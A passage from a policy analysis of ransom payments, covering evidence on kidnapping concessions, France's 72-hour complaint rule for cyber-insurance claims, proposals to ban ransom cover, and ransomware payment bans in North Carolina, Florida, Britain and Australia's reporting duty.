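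They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26 to 57 percent. In an earlier study cited by Detotto and colleagues, Brandt and Sandler estimated that each concession led to two or three more abductions.

These effects are large, but the ranges for 1978 and 2001 don't overlap, so the size depends heavily on the period. The concessions also may not have caused the kidnappings. Controlling territory helps a group win concessions, because it can hold hostages for months, and also makes it easier to kidnap more people. Concessions and kidnappings would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

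Critics similarly question whether refusing concessions works as well as it appears to. HSToday's *A 50 Year Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* argues that kidnappings in Latin America declined because governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally, and that attacks on embassies declined partly because the buildings were heavily fortified. It says people then credited the declines to the policy of refusing concessions. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, also disputes that refusing makes a country's citizens less attractive targets.

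The United States refuses concessions, yet it had more kidnap victims than any other country in Brandt and colleagues' research, with 84 since 2001. Sandler answered that there would have been even more if the country had paid. That may be right, since Americans are valuable to terrorists for publicity as well as money. The number of American victims therefore can't show on its own whether refusing concessions deters kidnapping.

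I find the basic claim convincing, that successful ransoms encourage more kidnapping, but wouldn't rely on any of the percentages.

### The cost to hostages

A government that refuses to pay ransoms endangers current hostages to protect other people. In 1973, terrorists holding diplomats in Khartoum killed two Americans and a Belgian shortly after President Nixon publicly refused to give in to their demands. Before Islamic State beheaded the American journalist James Foley in 2014, a senior official reportedly told his family that they could face prosecution if they paid a ransom.

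Refusing to pay can still save lives overall if it prevents enough kidnappings to outweigh the added danger to each hostage. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings when governments refuse and 164 when they pay, and 10 percent of hostages die when they pay. About 16 hostages would die if governments paid, so refusing would save lives only if it led to the deaths of fewer than 16 percent of hostages. With the lowest estimate of 126 kidnappings when governments pay, the limit would be just under 13 percent.

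In Italy, 79 of the 654 hostages (12 percent) died. Barbieri and Mete saw no marked change in the death rate apart from a brief rise in 1989, but there were too few kidnappings after 1991 to rule out an effect of the freeze. Tougher sentences may have put hostages in more danger than the freeze did. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that more hostages died after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because killing a hostage then added less to the sentence. The trend reversed when Italy raised the penalty for murder as well.

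### What carries over to ransomware

An asset freeze would be hard to use against ransomware. Italian kidnappings in the 1990s lasted an average of 74 days, which gave judges time to act. But Lake City approved its ransom two weeks after the attack, and n0n names its victims after about three days. Freezing a company's accounts could also add to the damage by stopping it from paying its staff and suppliers. Italy let owners keep running their businesses during a freeze, but a large company makes hundreds of payments a day, and someone would have to check that none was a ransom. A parent company abroad could also pay the ransom.

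Banning insurers from refunding ransoms is much simpler than banning the payments themselves. Insurers are far fewer than possible victims, and they need licences and keep records of claims. If the ban covered every ransom, an insurer also wouldn't have to work out whether the attacker was a terrorist or a sanctioned gang. But victims could still pay with their own money, so the ban would remove only the extra income that extortionists get because of insurance.

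Companies can hide a ransom more easily than families can hide a kidnapping, because a firm that gets its files back may never need to tell anyone outside. Even in Italy, an asset freeze could fail once the victim was home. In 1994 a judge told the constitutional court that a freed hostage seemed likely to pay the kidnappers after the freeze ended.

Under an insurance ban, a dishonest response firm could pay the ransom and bill it as "data recovery", which the insurer could still reimburse. Britain's test of "reasonable cause to suspect" would help, because an insurer that received a $400,000 bill for two days' work would have good reason to ask what the money was for.

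The biggest difference from kidnapping in Italy is that ransomware gangs can attack almost any country. The 'Ndrangheta took its victims from Italy and relied on hiding places in Calabria. If a country supplies 5 percent of a ransomware gang's ransoms and all the victims there stop paying, the gang loses only 5 percent of its income. A gang that chooses its targets can make up the loss by attacking other countries instead, which at least protects the country with the ban. But a gang that attacks whoever is vulnerable, as the LockBit affiliate described, may keep attacking that country's companies even though they no longer pay.

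## Restricting ransom cover: France and the proposals to end it

In October 2021, a French parliamentary report recommended a legal ban on refunding cyber ransoms. The law that France published in January 2023 only stops insurers from compensating businesses that fail to report an attack within 72 hours.

### From AXA's decision to the 2023 law

At a French Senate roundtable in April 2021, the cybercrime prosecutor Johanna Brousse said that "regarding ransomware, we don't pay and we won't pay." The next month AXA, one of Europe's five largest insurers, stopped selling new policies in France that reimburse ransoms, according to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2021). Existing policies kept their ransom cover, and AXA still covered the cost of responding to an attack and recovering from it.

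AXA's decision probably had little effect on criminals, because French companies could buy ransom cover elsewhere. In 2022, the law professor Touzain noted in *Le développement de l'assurance du risque cyber* that many French policies still offered it, although it wasn't clear that this was legal.

The deputy Valéria Faure-Muntian wrote the parliamentary report, according to a note from the employers' federation MEDEF (2023). *Rapport parlementaire sur la cyberassurance*, a summary by the insurance broker Verspieren, explains that a ban could reduce what victims pay and therefore the money available to criminal networks, which is the financing effect discussed earlier.

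The French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) wanted to keep ransom cover but make it conditional on a complaint to the authorities. Touzain describes this as a compromise between victims' need for compensation, French insurers' need to compete with insurers in European countries that allow ransom cover, and the police's need for information about attacks. The Treasury also wanted more companies to buy cyber insurance. Its press release on the plan, *Assurance du risque cyber* (2022), reports that 84 percent of large French companies had a cyber policy in 2021, but fewer than 0.3 percent of small and medium-sized ones did.

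Some lawyers objected. *L'indemnisation des rançons* (2022), an article in a French law journal, argued that reimbursing ransoms contradicts the national cybersecurity agency's advice.

One version of the bill required victims to file a complaint within 24 hours of the attack and before any ransom payment. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed deleting this condition and the word "ransom", on the grounds that naming ransoms in the law would suggest that France tolerates reimbursing them. A committee settled on 48 hours, and *Amendement n° 1079* (Valentin, 2022) extended this to 72 hours to give companies more time.

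The rule took effect on April 24, 2023, according to JD Supra (2023). It is now article L. 12-10-1 of the insurance code, and the text reproduced by French Business Law comes down to three points:

- An insurer can compensate a victim for losses from an attack on a computer system only if the victim files a complaint with the authorities.
- The victim must file it within 72 hours of learning about the attack.
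- The rule applies to organisations, and to individuals only in their professional activity.

The article therefore covers every kind of loss from an attack and never mentions ransoms. The deadline runs from when the victim notices the damage, according to the Direction générale du Trésor's *FAQ sur l'obligation de dépôt de plainte en cas de cyberattaque*. The victim has to file a formal complaint, and calling the police isn't enough. A company that misses the deadline loses its compensation for lost business, repairs and any ransom it paid, though its policy can still pay for emergency assistance.

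This gives companies a strong reason to report attacks, but hardly any reason to refuse to pay. Suppose a firm discovers an attack on Monday morning, pays a €500,000 ransom on Tuesday and files a complaint on Wednesday. It has met the deadline, so if its policy covers ransoms, the insurer can reimburse it. Filing the complaint costs almost nothing, so paying the ransom is no more expensive for the firm than before. Under the 24-hour version, the police would at least have heard about the attack before the firm paid.

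### What has happened since

AMRAE's *Light Upon Cyber Insurance* (2026) has figures from 12 brokers and an insurer on the French market. AMRAE is an association of corporate risk managers, who buy insurance for their companies.

| Year | Premiums | Claims paid | Claims as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €87 million | €73 million | 84% |
| 2020 | €130 million | €217 million | 167% |
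| 2021 | €183 million | €164 million | 89% |
| 2022 | €316 million | €71 million | 22% |
| 2023 | €328 million | €38 million | 12% |
| 2024 | €317 million | €55 million | 17% |
| 2025 | €306 million | €83 million | 27% |

The biggest fall in claims came in 2022, before the law took effect, and claims have more than doubled since 2023. These figures include every kind of cyber loss, so they can't show whether insurers reimbursed fewer ransoms.

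The law doesn't seem to have discouraged companies from buying insurance. The number of insured companies in AMRAE's data rose by 49 percent in 2025, to 20,996. The law may not have caused that increase, since premium rates fell sharply that year and new brokers were selling technical support along with the policies.

Comparing the number of complaints before and after April 2023 would be a better test of the law. Acquaviva, Molac and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Amendement n° CL450* that the government report the number of complaints to parliament by September 2024, but deputies rejected the amendment.

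Lawyers and companies have complained about how the rule works. After the rule's first year, Sorribes and Ramos-Guerrero (2024) called it difficult to apply in *Loi Lopmi*. Fenoll and George (2026) report in *Le délai de déclaration d'une cyberattaque devient la clé de l'indemnisation* that AMRAE considers 72 hours too short to work out what an attack has done to a company and its subsidiaries. AMRAE also argues that companies file complaints mainly to avoid losing their cover, and that trivial complaints could swamp prosecutors. It says some companies insure outside France to avoid the rule, which covers only policies governed by the French insurance code.

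AMRAE proposes starting the 72 hours when the company notifies its insurer. Complaints would then contain more detail, but a company could delay the deadline by waiting to call its insurer. AMRAE wanted this change in a cybersecurity bill, which the National Assembly adopted in November 2026, according to Dalloz Actualité's *L'Assemblée adopte enfin le projet de loi cybersécurité*. It is unclear whether the adopted bill includes the change.

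### Ban one part of the policy, require the rest

The American legal scholars Kyle Logue and Adam Shniderman proposed going much further in *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance* (2021). They would stop insurers from reimbursing ransoms, except when lives are at risk, and would require property and casualty insurers to cover the other costs of a ransomware attack.

Requiring recovery cover matters as much as banning ransom cover. For the firm in the earlier example, which had both kinds of cover, paying the ransom would cost £500,000 under the proposal instead of £50,000, while refusing would still cost £50,000. If the government only banned ransom cover, a firm with no recovery cover and £900,000 in losses would still want to pay the £500,000 ransom.

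Required cover could also help small firms that buy ordinary business insurance but no cyber policy. But their premiums would rise, and insurers might avoid firms with poor security.

The exception for threats to life is hard to oppose, but it could make hospitals more attractive targets. If a hospital can be reimbursed for a ransom and a factory can't, a gang that chooses its victims has a reason to choose the hospital.

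### Are ransoms uninsurable?

Ramjee and Leverett (2025), in *From ransoms to ruin*, a paper published by Cambridge University Press, argue for ending ransom cover to protect insurers themselves. They start from ruin theory, the mathematics of how likely an insurer is to run out of money. An insurer's assets at time t are

assets = starting reserves + premium rate × t − all claims so far

and the insurer is ruined if this ever falls below zero.

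The timing of claims matters as well as their total. Suppose an insurer has $5 million in reserves, collects $1 million a month in premiums, and faces twelve claims of $800,000 each in a year. If one claim arrives each month, the insurer ends the year with $7.4 million. If all twelve arrive in the first month, it is insolvent, with a shortfall of $3.6 million, even though the year's premiums would have covered the claims.

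The classical models estimate the chance of this by assuming that claims are independent, so knowing one claim doesn't help the insurer predict the next, and identically distributed, so every claim has the same chance of being any given size. The models also need the average claim to be finite. With some very uneven distributions, the average never settles at a fixed value, because an even larger claim eventually pushes it up.

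Ramjee and Leverett tested these assumptions on 121,762 bitcoin payments to 145 types of ransomware from 2011 to 2024, worth about $1.28 billion in total. They found three main problems:

1. Payments differ greatly between types of ransomware. WannaCry, which hit more than 300,000 computers in 2017, asked for $300 and later $600, while the gang behind Ryuk negotiated a separate price with each victim.
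2. Payments are not independent. Within most types of ransomware, large payments tend to follow other large payments.
3. A few payments are enormous. The median was about $252 and the average about $10,500, but the largest was $24.8 million.

One paper concludes that insurers who rely on the classical models shouldn't treat ransoms as insurable. It suggests that regulators could stop insurers from covering ransoms while still allowing cover for investigation, repairs and lost business. A company's board would then have to decide whether to spend the company's own money on a ransom.

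The first problem is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one gang always collects $10,000 and another always collects $1 million, and each new claim is equally likely to come from either. Although the gangs' ransoms differ, every claim has the same distribution, with an average of $505,000, so the insurer can price the cover. Its premiums would be too low if the $1 million gang drove out the other, because the average claim would nearly double while the premiums set last year stayed the same.

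Ransoms do seem to change in this way. The average payment in the last three years of the data was about $186,000, almost 18 times the average for the whole period. Ramjee and Leverett also found a correlation of 0.31 between payment size and time. In a sample this large, that is a clear upward trend and supports their case, although they call the correlation low and suggest that payments may be independent of time.

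Very large payments matter less to insurers than to victims because policies have limits. If a policy caps ransoms at $250,000, even the $24.8 million payment would have cost the insurer only $250,000. Capped claims always have a finite average, however much the ransoms vary. Ramjee and Leverett acknowledge that insurers are most at risk of exhausting their reserves if policies have no sub-limits.

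Most of the payments in the data would never have become insurance claims. Even over the last three years, the median payment was only $396. According to AMRAE, the average French business with a turnover under €2 million has a deductible of €1,076, so it would have paid a ransom that small itself. An insurer would need to run the same tests on its own claims.

Removing ransom cover could even worsen an insurer's finances. In the earlier example with useless backups, if a ban on ransom cover persuaded the firm not to pay, it would cost the insurer another £400,000. Ramjee and Leverett don't extend their argument to losses other than ransoms, but a mass attack could lead hundreds of companies to claim for lost business at once.

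French insurers have already had a year like the ones Ramjee and Leverett worry about. In 2020 they paid out €1.67 for every €1 they collected, and AMRAE says four claims of between €10 million and €40 million drove the rise in the cost of claims from large companies. Two years later, premiums had more than doubled and claims had fallen to 22 percent of premiums. Insurers can change their prices and terms every year, whereas the classical model assumes a constant premium. A worse year could still bankrupt an insurer before it could make those changes.

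The paper makes a good case for its recommendations of caps on ransom cover, larger reserves and closer checks on insurers' models, but a weaker case for a ban. It doesn't model how a ban would affect criminals, and an insurer with plenty of money can do as much to make extortion profitable as one that is short of it.

### What firms would do without ransom cover

Pain and Noordhoek accept that a ban on reimbursing ransoms would probably discourage some attacks, but they call bans a blunt instrument that may not work unless many countries adopt them.

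Some firms would still pay ransoms with their own money, which is the most obvious objection to ending ransom cover, but fewer would pay than now if they kept their recovery cover. A firm that would lose £50,000 by refusing would spend £500,000 on a ransom only if it were desperate or very worried about stolen data. Firms without recovery cover would change their behaviour less, because many already pay for everything themselves.

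Some firms could fail if ransom cover ended. Insurance pays for close to 70 percent of what an incident costs small and medium-sized policyholders in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026). At that rate, a firm facing costs of £900,000 after an attack would have to find about £270,000 itself. If it had only £200,000, it might go bankrupt, whereas it might have survived by paying a smaller ransom that its insurer refunded. Higher limits on recovery cover would help, but wouldn't save a firm whose customers leave before its systems are restored.

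The fear that victims would lose expert negotiators is less convincing, because a policy can pay for a negotiator without reimbursing the ransom. AXA, for example, kept its cover for responding to attacks. Most of the insurers Pain and Noordhoek consulted weren't worried by a ban on ransom payments, because customers would still want the experts that come with a policy. But some firms might stop buying insurance if it didn't cover ransoms, and they would lose access to those experts.

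Pain and Noordhoek also warn that an outright ban on payments could lead victims to pay in secret, or criminals to threaten property or people instead. This is a stronger objection to banning victims from paying than to banning insurers from refunding them, because a firm that pays a legal ransom with its own money has no crime to hide. In France, the firm would also have to report the attack to claim on its insurance for repairs.

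### Policy terms short of a ban

Insurers can also make paying a ransom more expensive for the victim without removing ransom cover. The table uses the same firm and £500,000 ransom. The firm also has recovery cover, so refusing to pay costs it £50,000 in every row.

| Policy term | Cost to the firm of paying £500,000 | Cost to the firm if the ransom rises by £100,000 | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
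| Full ransom cover | £50,000 | £0 | Neither |
| Sub-limit of £250,000 | £250,000 | £100,000 | Size of payment |
| Firm bears half the ransom above the retention | £275,000 | £50,000 | Both |
| Refund only with proof that the firm tried to recover | £50,000 with proof, £500,000 without | £0 with proof, £100,000 without | Payment rate |
| Recovery cover only | £500,000 | £100,000 | Both |

A lower sub-limit works well against large demands but has no effect on small ones. An attacker who has read the policy can set the demand at £300,000, the most the firm can pay without losing more than its retention. The ransom would be 40 percent smaller, but the firm would be no less likely to pay it.

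**Sharing the cost** affects smaller ransoms too. If the attacker asks for £150,000, the firm pays £100,000, compared with £50,000 under the sub-limit. This gives it a reason to refuse, and if it does pay, it saves 50 pence for every pound its negotiator takes off the demand. But a firm with useless backups and little cash may be unable to afford its share.

**Requiring proof that a firm tried to recover** mainly lowers the payment rate, by stopping firms with working backups from paying for convenience. Once a firm has that proof, it has no financial reason to care how large the ransom is. The requirement is little use against pure data theft, because there is nothing to restore. In those cases, an insurer could ask for written evidence that paying would reduce the harm from the stolen data being published, but this would often be hard to provide.

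**Cover for recovery only** should reduce the payment rate and the size of payments the most. But it leaves the insurer better off if the firm pays, as in the earlier example, so the firm would need a negotiator who doesn't depend on the insurer for work.

In the Dutch police records, insured victims paid ransoms 2.8 times as large, but the researchers found no effect on whether victims paid. This favours terms that limit the size of payments. Requiring the firm to pay a share of any ransom above the retention looks like the best compromise, because it gives the firm a reason to bargain without leaving it to pay the whole amount. Insurers could also add a low sub-limit for the few very large ransoms that bring extortionists much of their money. Pain and Noordhoek note that insurers can vary such terms with a customer's security, so a firm that tests its backups could pay a smaller share.

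Insurers may not keep strict terms for long unless a law requires them to. AMRAE reports that the average deductible for French companies with a turnover of €10 million to €50 million fell from €17,917 in 2024 to €10,611 in 2025, as insurers competed for customers. A regulator could require every policy to make the victim pay half of any ransom. It would also have to stop firms from buying a second policy to cover their half, and some would probably look for one abroad.

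## Banning ransomware payments: two US states and Britain

A ban on paying ransoms goes further than any limit on insurance for ransoms, because a victim forbidden to pay has no ransom to claim back. North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying ransoms in November 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. On December 3, 2026, the British government said it would ban payments by the public sector and by companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs.

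### What the two state laws forbid

The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* (2021) bars state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with anyone who has encrypted their data and offers to decrypt it for a ransom. They must consult the state's Department of Information Technology instead. The law also applies to courts, school districts, community colleges and the state university.

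A North Carolina county could apparently still pay a gang that copied its files without encrypting them and threatened to publish them. That gap matters more now than in 2021 because gangs rely more on data theft.

Under Florida's one-sentence rule, a state agency, county or municipality "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand" (Florida Senate, *Ransomware incident compliance*, 2023). The Florida Senate's bill text covers threats to publish data, but only if the attacker has introduced software into the victim's system, so a thief who logged in with a stolen password might fall outside it. Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms* adds that the law appears to leave out school districts and universities. The law also seems to let victims talk to attackers, which can help them learn about the attack or delay publication.

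Lake City is a Florida municipality, so it could not legally repeat its 2019 payment. Neither law mentions insurers. Lake City's insurers reimbursed the city after it had paid, so a ban on paying would also have prevented the reimbursement. It is less clear whether a ban would stop an insurer from paying the attackers directly. A New York bill described in Route Fifty's *NC prohibits agencies from paying ransoms* (2022) addressed this by also forbidding victims to "have another entity pay on their behalf". The bill would have covered private businesses too, which American law generally allows to pay, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024).

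### Did attacks on public bodies fall?

North Carolina's local governments, community colleges and public schools reported 17 ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2019 and 17 more in 2020, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *NC's Whole of State* (2021). Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports ten public victims in the first half of 2022, soon after the ban began. The article describes attacks as higher than in 2021 but below the 2020 peak, though the comparison with 2020 sets part of a year against a full one. At the same pace, 2022 would have ended with 20 attacks, more than in 2020.

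This doesn't prove that the ban failed. Attacks were rising across the country, and the law also made public bodies report them to the state, so the count could have risen even if attacks hadn't. The numbers are also very small. If a state averages 17 attacks a year, chance alone will often move the count by four in either direction. A ban that prevented 30 percent of attacks would lower the average to 12, and four years of figures from before the ban and four from after would barely be enough to detect that.

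A better test would compare North Carolina and Florida with states that have no ban. If attacks on public bodies rose by 20 percent in North Carolina and by 50 percent in similar states, for example, the ban might have prevented some attacks even though the total went up. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The closest evidence on whether these bans reduce attacks comes from the co-chairs of the Ransomware Task Force, a group of security experts from companies, non-profits and government. In *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) wrote that attacks had not clearly decreased where governments banned themselves from paying. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they were referring to Florida and North Carolina. The memo gives no figures, and one of its eight signatories works for CFC Underwriting, which sells cyber insurance.

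More recent evidence is no better. NC Newsline's *After North Carolina cyberattacks, IT officials warn General Assembly of poor preparedness* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the state's chief information security officer told lawmakers that North Carolina was "seeing a lot more activity" and faced more than 10 billion attempted attacks a month. That total includes unauthorised scans of networks, so it is almost useless as a measure of ransomware.

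The evidence that the ban stopped payments is somewhat better. None of the ten public victims in early 2022 paid. If, without the ban, each had been as likely to pay as Coveware's clients were that year (41 percent), the chance of all ten refusing would have been about 0.5 percent. If each had been only 20 percent likely to pay, that chance would have been 11 percent. A public body that paid illegally would also be unlikely to admit it.

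Public bodies can be worthwhile targets when they are allowed to pay. Sophos' *The state of ransomware in state and local government 2024* (2024) reports that 54 percent of state and local governments paid the ransom after attackers encrypted their data, close to the 56 percent for all organisations. The median payment was $2.2 million, though only 49 of the governments that paid disclosed the amount.

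North Carolina's chief information officer told Government Technology that the ban would be a deterrent "down the road". John Stark, a cybersecurity consultant who teaches at Duke University, doubted that hackers know or care about the laws of individual states. Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the task force, said in Government Technology's *Banning ransomware payments brings new challenges* that state bans keep taxpayers' money from criminals but are too small to have a big effect on ransomware.

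Galinkin, whose formula for an attacker's profit appeared earlier, warned that victims could lose data permanently unless the state also paid for better backups. The bill provided no money for backups. A state task force visits victims and helps them recover, which can take weeks. But in 2026 the security chief said that North Carolina earmarked less recurring money for cybersecurity than any other state.

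### Britain's plan, from three measures to two

The British government consulted the public from January to April 2025 on three measures:

1. A ban on payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure.
2. A "payment prevention regime", under which other victims would have to notify the government before paying.
3. A duty to report ransomware attacks, whether or not the victim planned to pay.

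The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) records 273 responses to the consultation. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72 percent of respondents supported the ban and 60 percent expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Only 47 percent wanted the notification rule to apply to the whole economy. These figures measure opinion among people who chose to respond, so they aren't evidence that a ban would work.

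In July 2025 the government said it would develop all three measures and publish the details in a National Cyber Action Plan, originally due by the end of that year. The journalist Martin (2026) reports in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that officials postponed the plan in July 2026, amid Keir Starmer's resignation as prime minister, and again in November. It had not appeared by December 5, and officials were aiming for December 9.

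The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) confirms the ban and says that medium and large businesses will have to report attacks. The government intends to put both measures into the National Security Bill. According to Martin (2026) in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, victims will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. According to BBC reporting cited by Zorz (2026) in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, the ban will also apply to pure data theft, and organisations that break it could face fines.

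| | North Carolina | Florida | Britain (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Public schools | Covered | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Private infrastructure operators | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Data theft without encryption | Not covered | Covered if the attacker introduced software | Covered |
| Talking to attackers | Banned | Apparently allowed | Not announced |

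The government has dropped its plan to make victims notify it before paying a ransom. Suppose a large retailer, which the ban doesn't cover, discovers an attack on June 1. It must report the attack by June 4, but it can pay on June 15 and disclose the payment afterwards. Officials would have known about the attack for 11 days, but the announced rules give them no power to delay the payment while they check for sanctions. Under the old plan, they could have tried to block a payment that broke sanctions law.

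MacColl wanted insurers to require early notice from their policyholders, and the old plan would have extended that requirement to every victim. But it could have slowed victims down when they most needed to act quickly. WiredGov's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* (2026) argued that ending payments would require a network of accredited incident responders who could move as quickly as the criminals.

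### Would criminals leave hospitals alone?

The government argues that criminals will stop attacking organisations that can't pay them. Zorz reports that some of the 38 participants at a RUSI workshop in early 2025 doubted this. The participants included security chiefs, incident responders, insurers and officials. The doubters thought that most attackers take whatever victims they can get rather than targeting Britain, much as the LockBit affiliate described.

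Others worry that gangs will switch to attacking private firms that can still pay. Both objections are plausible, but they can't both be true of the same gang. Suppose a gang attacks 100 British organisations a year, 30 of them covered by the ban, and collects an average of £50,000 per attack.

| | Attacks on covered organisations | Attacks on other organisations | Gang's income |
|---|---|---|---|
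| Before the ban | 30 | 70 | £5 million |
| The gang attacks whoever is vulnerable | 30 | 70 | £3.5 million |
| The gang switches to firms that can pay | 0 | 100 | £5 million |

If a gang is opportunistic, the ban cuts its income but doesn't protect hospitals. If the gang is selective, it attacks hospitals less and other firms more, and loses no income. The government wants to protect hospitals and reduce gangs' income, and it can do some of both only if there are gangs of both kinds, or if switching targets takes gangs time and money.

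A 30 percent drop in average income from British victims would still leave the opportunistic gang with plenty of profit, though it might eventually lead the gang to attack less. In the Dutch files, an average successful attack brought in about 11 times Galinkin's estimate of its cost.

The government will tell companies privately that they count as critical infrastructure, and for security reasons it won't publish a full list. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, a government spokesperson didn't respond.

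This is less of a problem for hospitals, schools and councils, which anyone can recognise, than for private companies. If ten of 100 companies that look alike from outside are secretly on the list, and a fifth of the 100 would pay without a ban, then banning the ten from paying cuts the chance that a randomly chosen company pays from 20 to 18 percent. Attackers then have only slightly less reason to hit any of the 100, and no more reason to avoid the ten than the other 90. But the secrecy also limits displacement, because attackers can't deliberately switch from the ten to companies that can still pay.

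A gang that uses AI to sort stolen files, as the criminal in Anthropic's case did, could discover the secret by finding the government's letter to the company. By then it would already have the company's data, which it could still try to profit from, such as by selling it. The law firm Pinsent Masons raised the possibility that criminals would find other ways to make money from organisations that can't pay.

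### A hospital that can't recover

A ransomware attack on a hospital can endanger patients within hours. In June 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for the National Health Service. The attack disrupted five NHS trusts, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). This doesn't show whether a payment would have restored services sooner, but a hospital with unusable backups might see a decryption key as its only chance of restoring them.

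Ellie Ludlam, a cyber risk lawyer at Pinsent Masons, asked in 2025 how an organisation was supposed to recover if it could neither pay nor restore its systems. The government's standard answer is that payment doesn't guarantee recovery. Home Office minister Hanson (2025) repeated this in *Cybercrime*, a reply to a question about exemptions for infrastructure operators. It is true, as Ascension's experience with a faulty key from Black Basta shows, but an organisation that can't restore its systems may still be better off with an unreliable key than with none.

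The new government funding doesn't resolve Ludlam's question either. The government has promised £90 million alongside the ban for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban probably won't cover. It has separately allocated £154 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences, which may help prevent attacks on hospitals.

The trade-off depends on how much paying shortens the disruption. Suppose an attack disrupts a hospital for 60 days if the hospital refuses to pay and 45 days if it pays. If three hospitals in ten would pay, the average disruption without a ban is 55.5 days. A ban raises that to 60, so it reduces total disruption only if it prevents more than 7.5 percent of attacks. If paying cuts the disruption to 30 days, the ban must prevent more than 15 percent. Both thresholds are modest for a ban that works, but the North Carolina figures can't show that a ban prevents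 any attacks. The averages also obscure the harm to the few hospitals that might never recover some of their data.

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said there would be "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* (2025). The announcement a year later describes an "outright ban" for infrastructure operators and doesn't mention exemptions.

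Daniel and colleagues explain why exemptions from a ban cause problems. If criminals know which organisations are exempt, they will attack those first. If victims must apply for a waiver, few will apply, because they want to pay quickly and quietly. A ban with no exemptions could lead victims to pay in secret, and gangs might attack the services a government can least afford to lose, to see whether it gives in. Ron Pierce, who owns an IT firm in North Carolina, predicted that officials there would break the law as soon as an attack disabled an emergency call centre.

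The task force instead proposed preparing first. Its memo sets out 16 milestones that would take several years, including minimum security standards and a government fund to help victims recover. For a council that can't get insurance, such a fund would serve much the same purpose as insurance for recovery costs.

In 2025 the government was still deciding how the ban should treat suppliers such as Synnovis. If the ban leaves them out, a gang could disrupt a hospital by attacking a supplier that is still allowed to pay. Including them would stop that, but it would extend the ban to many small firms that may not know they are part of critical infrastructure.

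### Australia counts the payments

Australia considered banning ransom payments but decided to make businesses report them instead, according to The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy*. The reporting duty began on May 30, 2025, and applies to businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million and to those responsible for critical infrastructure. Australian Industry Group's *Mandatory ransomware payment reporting* (2025) reports that officials focused on guidance until the end of 2025 and began full enforcement, with possible fines, in January 2026.

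iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026) found that businesses reported 94 payments in the eight months to January 2026. Critical infrastructure operators made 19 of them, and between 7 and 13 other businesses paid each month.

At that pace, Australian organisations would make about 141 payments a year. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, responded to 127 extortion incidents of all kinds in 2022–23, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Cyber Security Legislation* (2024). Most victims don't pay, so although the figures come from different years, they suggest that the authorities used to miss many cases.

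The reporting duty doesn't make paying more expensive, so there is little reason to expect it to deter victims. The 94 reports can't show whether it did, because there is no matching count from before the duty began. They also can't be used to calculate a payment rate, since a business that refuses to pay has no payment to report. The British rules should provide better data on how often victims pay, because medium and large organisations will have to report attacks as well as payments.

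Australian businesses have one reason to be candid when they report ransomware payments. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Factsheet ransomware payment reporting*, the Signals Directorate can use the reports only to help the victim or for its intelligence work, and it doesn't enforce the reporting duty.

The reports could also help show whether insurance raises ransoms, because businesses must name any third party involved in making the payment. That might identify insurers that paid directly, though perhaps not those that reimbursed the victim later. The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting* (2025) called for the government to publish what it learns. The results would be much more useful if they included the amount of each ransom and whether the victim had ransom cover.

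### What happens to ransom cover

Ransom cover is worthless to an organisation that is banned from paying ransoms. It needs cover for recovery, lost business and legal claims. It is in the same position as the firm in the earlier example that had only recovery cover, except that it can't choose to pay the ransom with its own money.

Insurers would save the ransoms they now refund to these organisations but might face larger recovery bills. If its backups were useless, the firm in that example would cost its insurer £400,000 more by refusing to pay the ransom than by paying it. Insurers would therefore have reason to charge higher premiums to hospitals and councils with poor backups, or to refuse them cover. Some of these organisations already struggle to buy insurance.

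Ransom cover would remain legal for everyone else. If gangs switched to private firms, those firms would file more ransom claims, and insurers would probably raise premiums. Large private companies are among the most likely to have cyber insurance, so the ban could even increase the share of British ransoms that insurers reimburse.

The December 3 announcement doesn't mention insurers. The bill will need to settle whether an insurer or a foreign parent company may pay on behalf of a covered organisation. It could create a separate offence for insurers, as Britain did for terrorist ransoms in 2015. Daniel and colleagues wanted insurers to write any payment ban into their policies and reinsurance contracts before it took effect.

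### How much ransom income the ban could reach

Participants in the RUSI workshop thought Britain probably has a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. Nobody has published the share of British ransoms that comes from organisations the ban would cover. In Australia, infrastructure operators made 20 percent of reported payments. The British ban would cover the public sector as well as infrastructure operators.

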